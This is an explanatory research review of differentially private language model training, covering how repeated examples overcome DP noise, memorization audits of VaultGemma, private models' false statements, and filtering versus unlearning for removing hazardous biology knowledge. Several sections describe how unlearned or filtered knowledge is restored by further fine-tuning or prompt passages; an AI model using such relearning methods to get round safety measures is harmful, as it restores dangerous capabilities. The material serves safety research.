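Ramesh and colleagues came closest to directly testing how many examples a language model needs when they taught GPT-2 invented facts. The facts followed six templates, such as "the capital of [subject] is [object]", with made-up names like Zephyria and Mordath. Five facts appeared at each of six frequencies: 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 and 60 times per pass through the training data. The facts at a given frequency counted as learned if GPT-2 gave the right answers an average probability of at least 0.5.

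Training used C = 1, an average batch size of 64 and 15 passes over the data. If the data consisted only of these facts, it held 580 records, so q is about 0.11 and T is about 136. The paper's reported ε at σ = 1 is roughly what a dataset of that size would produce. The ratios below assume this dataset size and full agreement, which is reasonable for copies of the same sentence. They cover four of the five noisy settings.

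| σ | ε | Fewest appearances per pass at which the pretrained model learned | Estimated ratio at which learning began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,311 | Probably 7 | 39 to 90 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 60 | 77 to 154 |
| 0.7 | 13 | None, even at 60 | Above 110 |
| 1.0 | 6 | None, even at 60 | Above 77 |

The paper gives the threshold at ε = 1,311 as 30 in one sentence and 7 in another. The lower figure is more plausible. According to an appendix, the pretrained model learned at lower frequencies than a GPT-2 that started from random parameters, which needed 30 at this setting. A threshold of 30 would also fit badly with the other rows, because GPT-2 would have failed at a ratio of 193 under weak noise and succeeded at 154 under stronger noise.

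So learning began at a ratio somewhere around 100, not 1. If VaultGemma needed the same ratio, a fact would have to appear in almost 5,000 sequences whose gradients all pointed the same way. That number could easily be too high, since GPT-2 may have failed mostly because noise damaged the whole model. Relative to the batch size, the noise in GPT-2's training at σ = 0.7 was about 9,000 times as large as in VaultGemma's. Ramesh and colleagues froze GPT-2's embeddings (the tables that represent tokens and their positions), but even the smallest GPT-2 has about 85 million other parameters. The noise in each update was therefore about a hundred times as long as the sum of the 64 gradients could be, even if they all pointed the same way.

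The GPT-2 that started from random parameters learned no facts at any ε below 1,311. Earlier training evidently lowers the number of examples a model needs, which is encouraging for safety behavior taught after pretraining. Either version of GPT-2 might have learned the facts under stronger noise if they had appeared more than 60 times per pass.

### Repeated contact details in newer models

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, ran a similar test on four models with one to two billion parameters, including VaultGemma. They mixed 800 email addresses and phone numbers into 75,000 ordinary training examples, repeating each between 1 and 50 times, and fine-tuned the models for three passes. Then they gave each model the text before an address or number and checked whether the model completed it.

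The table shows the share that LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, reproduced.

| Copies in the data | Ordinary training | Clipping only | DP-SGD (ε = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64% | 2% | 0% |
| 20 | 95% | 39% | 0% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With clipping alone, the model needed more copies but eventually memorized the examples, much as the digit network mostly learned the 8s without noise. The effect varied between models. Clipping made no real difference to VaultGemma at 50 copies, and Gemma-3-1B reproduced more with clipping (83 percent) than without it (62 percent). With noise added, none of the four models reproduced any address or number at any frequency.

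The formula predicts this. With these settings, 50 copies in full agreement give a ratio of about 2.4/σ. For the ratio to reach 100, σ would have to be about 0.02, which is far too little noise for an ε of 5. Reproducing a phone number is a harder test than showing a behavior, because every digit has to be right, but Noor and colleagues found little sign of partial learning either. Under DP-SGD, the LLaMA model predicted contact details from its training data hardly better than similar ones it had never seen.

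In the same runs, noise also damaged skills that had plenty of training examples. One of the ordinary tasks, with 20,000 examples, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. LLaMA's accuracy was 81 percent with clipping alone and 47 percent with DP-SGD. VaultGemma's fell from 64 to 32 percent, which is no better than guessing among three answers. If all 20,000 examples had agreed, their ratio would have been about 960/σ, so this skill would have passed the test by a wide margin.

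### What the privacy guarantee allows several examples to do

The ratio estimates the likely combined effect of several examples. Group privacy, which follows from the ordinary guarantee, sets an upper limit on that effect.

Take a dataset D₀ with no examples of a behavior and add k of them one at a time, giving D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₖ. Each addition changes the dataset by one unit, so the (ε, δ) guarantee applies at every step. For the first two additions,

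Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

Each further addition multiplies the previous bound by e^ε and adds another δ. After k additions, the training procedure is still differentially private for the group, but ε becomes kε and δ becomes at most k·e^(kε)·δ.

The bound loosens quickly as the number of sequences grows. At VaultGemma's ε of 2, one sequence can raise a 1 percent chance to at most about 7 percent, and two can raise it to at most about 55 percent. With three, the bound exceeds 100 percent, so it no longer limits that chance. By the eleventh sequence, the δ term alone is greater than 1, so the guarantee doesn't limit the chance of any outcome.

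Part of this weakness comes from the general formula, which has to hold for any private procedure. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) works out the guarantee for DP-SGD specifically, using how many of the k examples are likely to fall into the same batch. With 2,000 updates and q = 0.01, the group's ε stays close to k times the ε for one example, with δ unchanged, even when it reaches about 50. Under the general formula, ε grows exponentially over the same range.

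No analysis can improve much on this without further assumptions, because some groups do have that much influence. Ganesh constructs one in which the k examples all have full-length gradients in the same direction and the rest of the data has zero gradient, so ρ = 1 and there is no competition. The privacy guarantee is weakest for groups whose gradients agree most, which are also the groups the model learns from most easily.

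The guarantee for one sequence therefore doesn't cover a fact or behavior that many sequences teach. Google makes the same point informally in its announcement of *VaultGemma*, saying that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in a single sequence but can generally supply one that many sequences contain. Google doesn't say how many sequences that takes. For three sequences, the guarantee already rules out almost nothing, but the estimated ratio is only 0.06, so the model would probably learn very little from them.

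When a behavior appears in more than a handful of sequences but fewer than several thousand, a developer has no useful privacy bound and no good grounds to expect the model to learn it. Three documents with instructions for spreading a pathogen would probably have little effect on the model, although the privacy guarantee for one sequence doesn't establish that. If thousands of biology papers each explain part of the same method, their gradients can add up, and the model may learn the method even though no single paper has much influence.

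## What private language models forget and what they keep

Google's researchers tested whether VaultGemma would reproduce its training data. They drew about a million samples from across that data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They counted a perfect match as exact memorization and a match with up to 10 percent edits as approximate memorization. Every Gemma model trained without noise reproduced some text, but VaultGemma reproduced none, even though it used the recipe of Gemma 2, which memorized more than Gemma 3.

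The noise also kept the model from learning much that Google wanted it to learn. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without noise, and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (social situations, three choices) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| ARC-E (school science, usually four choices) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
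| HellaSwag (how a passage continues, four choices) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (trivia with no choices offered) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier, but the loss is uneven. Guessing would score about 33 on SIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, and almost nothing on TriviaQA. VaultGemma keeps about 80 percent of Gemma 3's advantage over guessing on SIQA, but only 28 percent on TriviaQA. Trivia depends on particular facts, many of which appear in few documents, so this is roughly what we would expect if noise mainly erased rare information. The comparison is loose because the two models also differ in their training data and design.

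### Text that appears many times

A random sample of web text consists mostly of passages that appear once, and even ordinary models rarely memorize those. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, therefore repeated the test on text that a model was more likely to have memorized. They selected passages that appeared at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text, and whose first 50 tokens were always followed by the same text there. They excluded passages whose continuation was repetitive or already appeared in those 50 tokens, which left 14,460 passages.

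| Model | Exact match, one try | Within 10% of edits, one try | Exact match, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B (trained with noise) | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not given |

On these passages, VaultGemma reproduced about 30 percent less than LLaMA-3.2-1B, which is the same size, or Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data. So noise that seemed to eliminate memorization in Google's test only reduced it in this one.

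A passage that appears five times in the Pile may appear thousands of times in VaultGemma's training data, which is far larger and which Diwan and colleagues could not access. In one of their examples, the model completes a long checksum from the standard code that loads jQuery, a software library, and very many web pages contain that code word for word. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier rough estimate that VaultGemma needs thousands of copies, and it doesn't show that five are enough to overcome the noise.

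Diwan and colleagues also looked for personal information. They gave VaultGemma 200 short openings such as "Email address of Sarah is", using ten common first names, and searched the web for whatever the model produced. In two cases the details belonged to a real person, and one of these completions gave a council employee's full name, employer and web address. They acknowledge that these matches are weak evidence of memorization, because nobody outside Google can check whether the details were in the training data. They also report no comparison with an ordinary model.

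Neither result contradicts the formal guarantee, which covers each copy of a passage separately. Even for a passage that appears once, the guarantee limits only how much its presence helps someone extract it. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, work out that limit. Let κ be the chance of guessing the text correctly without access to the model. If δ is negligible and the attacker has one guess,

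chance of extraction ≤ the smaller of e^ε · κ and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − κ).

At VaultGemma's ε of 2, someone's chance of guessing a phone number can rise from one in ten million to at most about seven in ten million. For a stock phrase that anyone would guess half the time, the limit is 93 percent, which rules out very little. A model can therefore reproduce predictable text without having memorized it, which may explain some of the matches in both tests.

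### General skills and particular details

Fine-tuning experiments show more directly what private models keep, because the experimenters know exactly what is in the data. Besides the comparison described earlier, Noor and colleagues ran a broader one, choosing the training settings separately for each model. The table shows two of the four models.

| Measure | Gemma 2 2B, no DP | Gemma 2 2B, ε = 5 | VaultGemma, no DP | VaultGemma, ε = 5 |
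|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the topic of a news story (accuracy) | 92.6% | 87.2% | 90.7% | 83.3% |
| Judging how two sentences relate (accuracy) | 87.2% | 79.2% | 59.9% | 36.7% |
| Finding personal details in a text it is given (F1 score) | 99.5% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Reproducing a detail planted 50 times in training | 97.5% | 0% | 97.5% | 0% |

The last two rows both concern personal details. The models trained on 35,000 examples of finding such details in a text, and with noise they still learned the task fairly well. The most repeated planted addresses and phone numbers appeared 50 times each, and with noise the models reproduced none of them. These experiments didn't test safety behaviors, but by analogy, a model trained with noise might keep a general ability to notice that someone is in distress and lose the particular response that one kind of emergency requires.

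Pretraining VaultGemma with DP noise did not stop it from memorizing details in later training without noise. A developer who pretrains a model this way can therefore probably still teach it particular responses in later safety training, if that training adds no noise.

Within the usual range, the exact value of ε made little difference. Noor and colleagues recovered no planted details at ε = 3, 5 or 8, and accuracy rose by at most about two percentage points from ε = 3 to ε = 8. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for code-writing models. Private fine-tuning significantly reduced the number of memorized snippets, with no significant differences among the private settings. In experiments by Du and colleagues, an ordinary fine-tuned GPT-2 recited a secret code that made up 0.25 percent of its training examples, or about 90 copies. Private training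 greatly weakened the model's memory of the secret code, even at a relatively high ε. If a rare behavior disappears at ε = 3, raising ε to 8 may therefore not bring it back.

### False statements where facts are missing

Ramesh and colleagues found that when private models failed to learn a fact, they usually wrote something false in its place rather than leaving it out. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data contained nothing from after 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI and 231 about science that editors had created after 2020. They then gave the model only a title and had it write the article. A second language model split the result into separate claims and checked each against the real article. The score is the percentage of claims that the real article supported.

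The table gives average scores, with 95 percent intervals where the paper reports them. The last column covers 250 older articles that were probably in GPT-J's pretraining data but were not in the fine-tuning data.

| GPT-J | New AI articles | New science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 (28.4 to 37.5) | 51.9 (48.9 to 55.0) | 29.7 |
| Fine-tuned without DP (ε = ∞) | 37.5 (33.2 to 42.0) | 56.1 (52.6 to 59.5) | 30.4 |
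| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.6 (29.2 to 38.2) | 53.6 (50.1 to 57.1) | 29.5 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.4 (27.3 to 35.7) | 53.6 (50.1 to 57.1) | 30.6 |

The differences are small in absolute terms but large relative to the four or five points that ordinary fine-tuning added. On the science articles, both private models gained 1.7 points, compared with 4.2 for the ordinary one. On the AI articles, the private model trained at ε = 16 gained 0.7 points and the one trained at ε = 8 lost 1.5. The private models probably did relatively better on science because many of the scientific concepts already appeared in GPT-J's pretraining data, while most of the AI products did not.

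The intervals overlap, but they mostly reflect how much the topics vary in difficulty. When Ramesh and colleagues compared the models on the same topics, the private models were significantly worse, except at ε = 16 on the AI articles. The choice of checking model matters more, because with a different one the gap on science articles shrank to between one and two points, and vanished when the models sampled words more randomly. The private and ordinary runs also used different batch sizes and numbers of passes, so noise and clipping may not account for the whole gap.

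Human ratings support the main finding. Computer science students checked claims that the ordinary model and the private model at ε = 16 made on 30 AI topics. On half of these topics, both models had scored at least 50 percent in the automatic check. For that half, the students found support in the source article for 54 percent of the ordinary model's claims and 32 percent of the private model's, so the automatic check may understate the damage.

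The private models wrote almost as much as the ordinary ones. At ε = 8, GPT-J made about 10.2 claims per AI article, compared with 11.1 without DP. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that writes and improves computer programs. When asked about it, the ordinary model wrongly claimed that it generates molecular structures, though that is still a task for software. Both private models described it as a shooter video game and gave details about its enemies or its developer.

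Private pretraining did more damage than private fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues gave the same titles to VaultGemma and several ordinary models without training them further.

| Model | New AI articles | New science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.6 (46.4 to 56.7) | 50.6 (47.4 to 53.7) | 26.7 (23.9 to 29.6) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 (44.2 to 54.5) | 50.4 (47.4 to 53.5) | 28.7 (25.9 to 31.6) |
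| VaultGemma 1B | 43.1 (38.5 to 47.7) | 39.1 (36.4 to 41.9) | 22.0 (19.6 to 24.7) |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 (24.3 to 31.5) | 39.3 (36.7 to 42.0) | 18.0 (15.9 to 20.2) |

No ordinary model matches VaultGemma in both size and training data, but Gemma 3 1B is the same size, Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data, and both scored well above it. On the science articles, VaultGemma scored about the same as GPT-2, even though its training data probably included those articles and GPT-2 was released before any of them existed. On the AI articles, VaultGemma scored 15 points higher than GPT-2. The difference may come from how often each subject appeared in training, since many web pages discuss products like ChatGPT and few discuss a topic like follicular drug delivery. Ramesh and colleagues didn't measure those frequencies.

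### How noise can lead to false statements

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and choosing one, even where it has learned nothing useful. GPT-J was fine-tuned on thousands of encyclopedia articles, so it had plenty of examples of how an article should sound, but only a few of what AlphaEvolve is. With noise added during training, it could still learn the form and fill in the content with guesses.

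Ramesh and colleagues measured how widely the models spread their probabilities by counting the tokens needed to cover 90 percent of the probability at each position. The private models needed more tokens, and a stricter ε increased the number further. If, for example, an ordinary model gives the correct name of a company's founder a probability of 70 percent and a private model gives it 40 percent, the chance of sampling a wrong name rises from 30 to 60 percent.

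The effect also appeared in a tiny model that only counts which word follows which. Of 25,000 possible statements, each naming a person, a food and a place, 2,000 were defined as true, and the model was trained on 200 of those. Adding noise to the counts gave some weight to pairs of words that had never occurred together. With more noise, the model produced more false statements.

A flatter distribution can't be the whole explanation, because the models often repeated the same false claim about a topic. If noise only spread the probabilities out, the private models' errors should vary from one attempt to the next. On the AI articles, the ordinary model repeated 49 true claims for every 100 false ones, and the model at ε = 8 repeated 34. The models also chose their words with little randomness, which favors the most probable token however flat the rest of the distribution is.

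These errors fit better with a change in which token the model ranks highest. At each position in a text, Ramesh and colleagues compared the sets of likely tokens in the private and ordinary models. At ε = 16, the overlap (1 means identical sets) was 0.71 on pretraining text and 0.62 on new text. The private model was less certain on pretraining text but mostly favored the same words as the ordinary model. It favored different words more often on new text, and those words were more often wrong.

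Measuring fluency did not reveal the problem. The private models' articles often had lower perplexity than the ordinary model's, meaning their wording was more predictable, which is usually a good sign. If safety behavior fails in the same way, a private model might answer the student who has swallowed pills in a calm and caring tone but give the wrong instructions. A test that scored only the tone, or only whether the model responded to the emergency, would miss the error.

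### Knowledge from earlier training

Private fine-tuning had little effect on what GPT-J had already learned. On the older articles, all four versions of the model scored between 29.5 and 30.6, and the version at ε = 8 scored highest. The private models' predictions were less certain on this material too, but the models did not make more errors.

One likely reason is that private fine-tuning changed the model very little. Ramesh and colleagues found that the private versions stayed much closer to the original GPT-J than the version fine-tuned without privacy did. They also trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones fixed, so private training of every parameter might change the model more. The test also measures average accuracy over 250 randomly chosen articles, so it could miss the loss of a few rare facts.

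This is why noise in fine-tuning comes too late to remove hazardous knowledge. The same result suggests that safety behavior learned in an earlier stage without noise would also survive, although an experiment on encyclopedia facts is only indirect evidence about behavior.

### Different results at the same ε

*Empirical Privacy Variance* shows that two private models with the same ε can differ widely in how much they memorize. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, an older model from Meta, on invented profiles of authors and then asked it which genre each author wrote in. They tried 60 combinations of batch size, number of updates and learning rate, adjusting the noise so that every run had the same (ε, δ). They discarded any model whose improvement in predicting new text was less than 90 percent of the best model's. Among the remaining models at ε = 8, some named the right genre for more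 than 80 percent of the authors and others for almost none.

These runs used a version of the data with extra paraphrases of each profile, so the facts were not strictly rare. The spread was wider for larger models, larger datasets and higher values of ε. The researchers tested two possible explanations but could not confirm either. An audit that estimates the effective ε from a finished model did not help predict which models had memorized more.

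Larger batches, more updates and a higher learning rate were all associated with more memorization, and the learning rate had the strongest effect. The ratio of push to noise in the previous section can't explain the learning rate's effect, because a constant learning rate cancels out of it. A low learning rate shrinks both the push and the noise, so training may end before the model has moved far enough to learn a detail, even if the ratio is high. This may also help explain why Xu and colleagues, who used a lower learning rate, found a much larger loss on the rare digit 8 than Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did.

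Training settings affect common skills as well. When Noor and colleagues used the same settings for every model, VaultGemma correctly named the topic of a news story only 48 percent of the time at ε = 5. With settings chosen for VaultGemma, it reached 83 percent at the same ε. A developer who sees a private model fail at a rare safety behavior should therefore try other settings before concluding that this level of privacy prevents the behavior. Success also depends on the settings, so a later run needs its own test even if ε is the same.

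## Choosing between noise, filtering and unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge

A developer who wants a model without hazardous knowledge can filter dangerous documents out of the training data, add noise while training on everything, or train normally and remove the knowledge afterwards, which is called unlearning. The main argument for noise is that it doesn't require anyone to specify what is dangerous, as filtering and unlearning both do.

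DP-SGD limited the influence of each of the roughly 12.7 billion sequences in VaultGemma's training data, including those nobody had read or recognized as dangerous. The limit is mathematically proven, so it doesn't depend on how well a classifier spots dangerous text. Tampering with the model through further training can't weaken the guarantee for a sequence unless that training uses the sequence again. If one sequence held a dangerous recipe that nobody could work out from the rest of the data, noise would be a very good way to keep it out of the model.

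### Where noise falls short

Much hazardous knowledge is probably more widespread than that. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the most lenient filter for text related to biological weapons removed 0.94 percent of the documents in a large collection of web text. The same share of VaultGemma's sequences would be about 120 million. These would cover many topics, but even if only one in a thousand helped to teach a particular method, that would be 120,000 sequences. By the earlier rough estimate, that could be enough for VaultGemma to learn the method even if the sequences' gradients agreed only slightly (ρ = 0.05). Group privacy offers no useful limit for that many sequences.

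A model might also assemble hazardous knowledge from ordinary science. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that researchers often call by the same name. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on them. Unlearning removes the whole concept that the examples represent, including what other examples taught about it. A model trained with differential privacy needs almost no work to untrain a single example, because no single example had much influence on it. But the model may still know the concept well, because many other documents taught parts of it.

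Noise also removes harmless or useful rare knowledge, such as the trivia that VaultGemma failed to learn, and private models often fill such gaps with false statements. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* that privacy methods meant to stop a model from memorizing wrong examples also discard valid but unusual ones that it needs.

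All of this assumes noise during pretraining, because noise in fine-tuning comes too late to remove what the model already knows.

### A test of hazardous knowledge

Researchers often measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which includes a part on biology, WMDP-Bio, and another on cyberattacks. WMDP-Bio consists of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to be close to dangerous knowledge without being dangerous. One asks which viral vector efficiently transfers genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a student of gene therapy would also need to know. A high score doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon, because that may also require the model to use tools or interpret images.

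A model can also score well above chance on the test without knowing the answers. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25 percent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. They therefore used two stricter versions. One keeps only the 868 questions that at least one of three other models got wrong when shown only the options. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the others.

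None of the studies in this section tested a model trained with DP-SGD on WMDP. The evidence for and against using noise to remove hazardous knowledge therefore comes from tests of such models on other facts, while filtering and unlearning have been tested directly.

### Filtering documents before pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in two stages. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological weapons, and the first stage let through any document containing fewer than two of those terms. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents passed. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, then classified the rest. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

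They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list caught, which was 8.4 percent of the main pretraining data and 9.4 percent of the data for a final stage. Another model used the same filter in the main stage but added the classifier in the final one, which reduced the share of data removed in that stage to 5 percent.

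The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of WMDP-Bio without visible options. They did better than chance on the multiple-choice version, but clearly worse than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. The collateral damage was much smaller than in VaultGemma, although these tests would probably miss the loss of a few rare facts or behaviors.

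They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on the 24,453 documents for two passes, or about 10,000 updates and 305 million tokens. The models still resisted, withstanding more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining. The attack took only 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker could get enough computing power but might struggle to get good data. WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

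Filtering can't stop a model from using dangerous text in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. This is a weakness in a model that anyone can download, but it could help a company that controls access to its model, because the company could connect a database of sensitive biology for vetted researchers only. Circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped models from using the passage. No defense the researchers tried withstood further training combined with a passage in the prompt.

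A developer also has to know what to filter, and filters miss things. Noise could limit the damage from a filter's mistakes, while the filter removes the repetition that noise can't handle. Suppose that 100,000 sequences teach a dangerous method and a filter catches 99 percent of them. With VaultGemma's settings and full agreement, the remaining 1,000 would have a ratio of push to noise of about 20. GPT-2 failed to learn invented facts at much higher ratios. This is only a calculation, and the developer would still face all the drawbacks of private pretraining.

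Filtering appears to work better for knowledge than for conduct. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other research groups that filtered out toxic or harmful text and sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate into misbehaving. They tentatively suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can emerge without those documents. A model may also need to understand a harm to avoid it. So a developer who filtered out everything about overdoses might produce an assistant that doesn't recognize one when the student mentions the pills.

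### Unlearning after training

Once a model exists, filtering would mean training it again from scratch. Unlearning tries to change the finished model instead. Most methods use two sets of text: a forget set, which shows what the model should lose, and a retain set, which shows what it should keep. Gradient difference is one of the simplest. It trains the model to minimize

−(loss on the forget set) + (loss on the retain set).

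The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so each update makes the dangerous text less probable while the second term protects everything else.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. RMU trains the model to push its activations at certain layers in a random direction on text in the forget set, so that it processes dangerous text as something close to gibberish. It also trains the model to keep its original activations on text in the retain set.

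Both methods need examples of the hazard. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this need with a method that finds statements a model makes confidently without evidence, traces them to particular parts of the network and suppresses those parts. But instructions for making a weapon are dangerous because they are correct, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing accurate content to remove still requires a policy or information about where the content came from.

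More seriously, unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking soon failed when they trained the model further on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons. The same training didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can quickly relearn unwanted knowledge even when the unlearning looks perfect. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, with Korean standing in for the unwanted knowledge, and a second model of the same design on English alone. They then trained the first model to imitate the second until the two gave nearly identical outputs on both languages. When they trained each model on Korean for up to 500 updates, the one that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the other,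 a difference that a developer could not have found by testing only the models' answers before this retraining.

### Damaging the weights, then distilling

In the same experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a new model, starting from random parameters, to imitate the English-only one. The new model relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation, and the student apparently learns only what the teacher's outputs show. This suggests that if a developer suppresses hazardous knowledge in a teacher and then distills the teacher into a new, randomly initialized student, most of the hidden knowledge won't transfer.

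Starting from random parameters is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging a copy of the teacher instead, then repairing it by distillation. They set the copy's parameters to

new parameters = (1 − α) · old parameters + α · β · N,

where N is a set of random values like those that a new network starts with. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, every parameter shrinks to 40 percent of its old value and gains random noise at 6 percent of the usual starting size. At α = 1 and β = 1, the copy is an entirely new network. A larger α makes the hidden knowledge harder to recover and the repair more expensive.

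At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent of the computing power and requiring labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. These results come from small models that unlearned either Korean or multiplication and division, which are much easier to separate from other knowledge than dangerous biology is.

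The noise in Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO) matters less than the name suggests. Changing β, the scale of the noise, usually made little difference, and Lee and colleagues set it to zero in the test on WMDP, so they only shrank the parameters. In that test, on Gemma 2 2B with α = 0.25, UNDO made knowledge of both biology and cyberattacks harder to restore, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by an average of 4.88 percent. Other methods achieved a similar balance in this test. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, because they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining.

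Unlike DP-SGD, this procedure offers no privacy guarantee, and it endangers rare safety behavior in a different way. The student model can learn only from the teacher model's outputs on the distillation text. If none of that text involves a student who has taken pills, the response to that emergency may disappear along with the hazardous knowledge. In the small-model experiments, Lee and colleagues usually stopped distilling once the student model had regained 95 percent of the teacher model's performance on the skills they wanted to keep. That average could hide the complete loss of a rare skill.

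### Frequent facts are harder to unlearn

Repetition weakens the protection from noise and also makes unlearning less effective. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) first tested this with 10,000 invented biographies. They trained four small GPT-2 models on them, showing one group of people ten times as often as the others. They then made the models unlearn facts about either the frequent or the infrequent people, using questions such as where someone worked.

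In the smallest model, the score on these questions fell below 20 percent for both groups. But when the researchers gave it the start of a biography to complete, it still supplied the supposedly forgotten employer about 20 percentage points more often for the frequent group than for the other. The gap between scores for answering questions and completing biographies was wider in larger models. Models trained to reply "I don't know" still scored 98 percent or above at completing biographies, so the training had hidden the facts without removing them.

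Krishnan and colleagues then used OLMo-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model whose training data is public. For each fact, they counted how often its subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in that data. They sorted the facts by this count and had the model unlearn 100 from either the top or the bottom group, using the middle group as the retain set.

| Type of fact | Median count, infrequent group | Median count, frequent group |
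|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |
| Mixed facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 |

The researchers tested the model in two ways. First, they asked it a reworded question. Second, they showed it a question with its answer, such as Beijing for the capital of China, and measured the probability it gave to "true" and "false". For the same amount of damage to the model's other abilities, scores on both tests fell more for infrequent facts than for frequent ones. With frequent facts, the model sometimes stopped giving the right answer but could still recognize it, and its true-or-false score stayed above 99 percent of its original level.

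The tests of collateral damage also gave conflicting results. After unlearning, OLMo-7B became worse at answering unrelated questions in its own words, while its scores on short versions of two multiple-choice benchmarks barely changed. Multiple-choice tests can therefore understate the damage from unlearning, and a developer who relies on them could miss harm to the kind of open-ended response needed in an emergency.

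Noise and unlearning both have the most trouble removing knowledge that many documents repeat, so unlearning is a poor backup for hazardous knowledge that noise leaves behind. Filtering depends less on how often a fact appears, as long as the filter catches most of the documents that contain it.

### Why memorized examples can also be hard to remove

*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) seems to conflict with the idea that infrequent facts are easy to remove. It ranks images by memorization score and treats the highly memorized ones as harder to forget. These tend to be atypical images with few others like them.

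This is because frequency counts how often something appears in the training data, while the memorization score depends on how much worse the model performs without one particular example. The invented figures below show how the two can diverge.

| Training example | How often its content appears | Correct with it | Correct without it | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A page that gives Beijing as China's capital | Millions of times | 100% | 100% | 0 |
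| The only page that gives a minor official's birthplace | Once | 90% | 0% | 0.9 |
| A typical handwritten 3 | Once, among thousands of similar 3s | 99% | 99% | 0 |

The two lines of research also have different goals, which match the distinction that Triantafillou and colleagues draw. Work on memorized examples mostly concerns untraining. To untrain the page about Beijing, a developer can leave the model unchanged, since it would know the capital without that page, but untraining the page about the official requires a large change. Krishnan and colleagues instead want the model to lose the fact itself, whichever documents taught it. The capital of China is then the harder fact to remove, because so many documents support it.

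*Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training across many separate datasets, supports this account. In the study, a model retrained without one participant's data still recognized much of it, because it had learned the same patterns from the other participants' data.

Even the infrequent books in OLMo-7B's data typically appeared near their authors' names more than a hundred times, so removing any one mention would have made little difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show how hard it is to unlearn a fact that appears only once. For such a fact the two goals coincide, because removing the influence of its only source also removes the fact.

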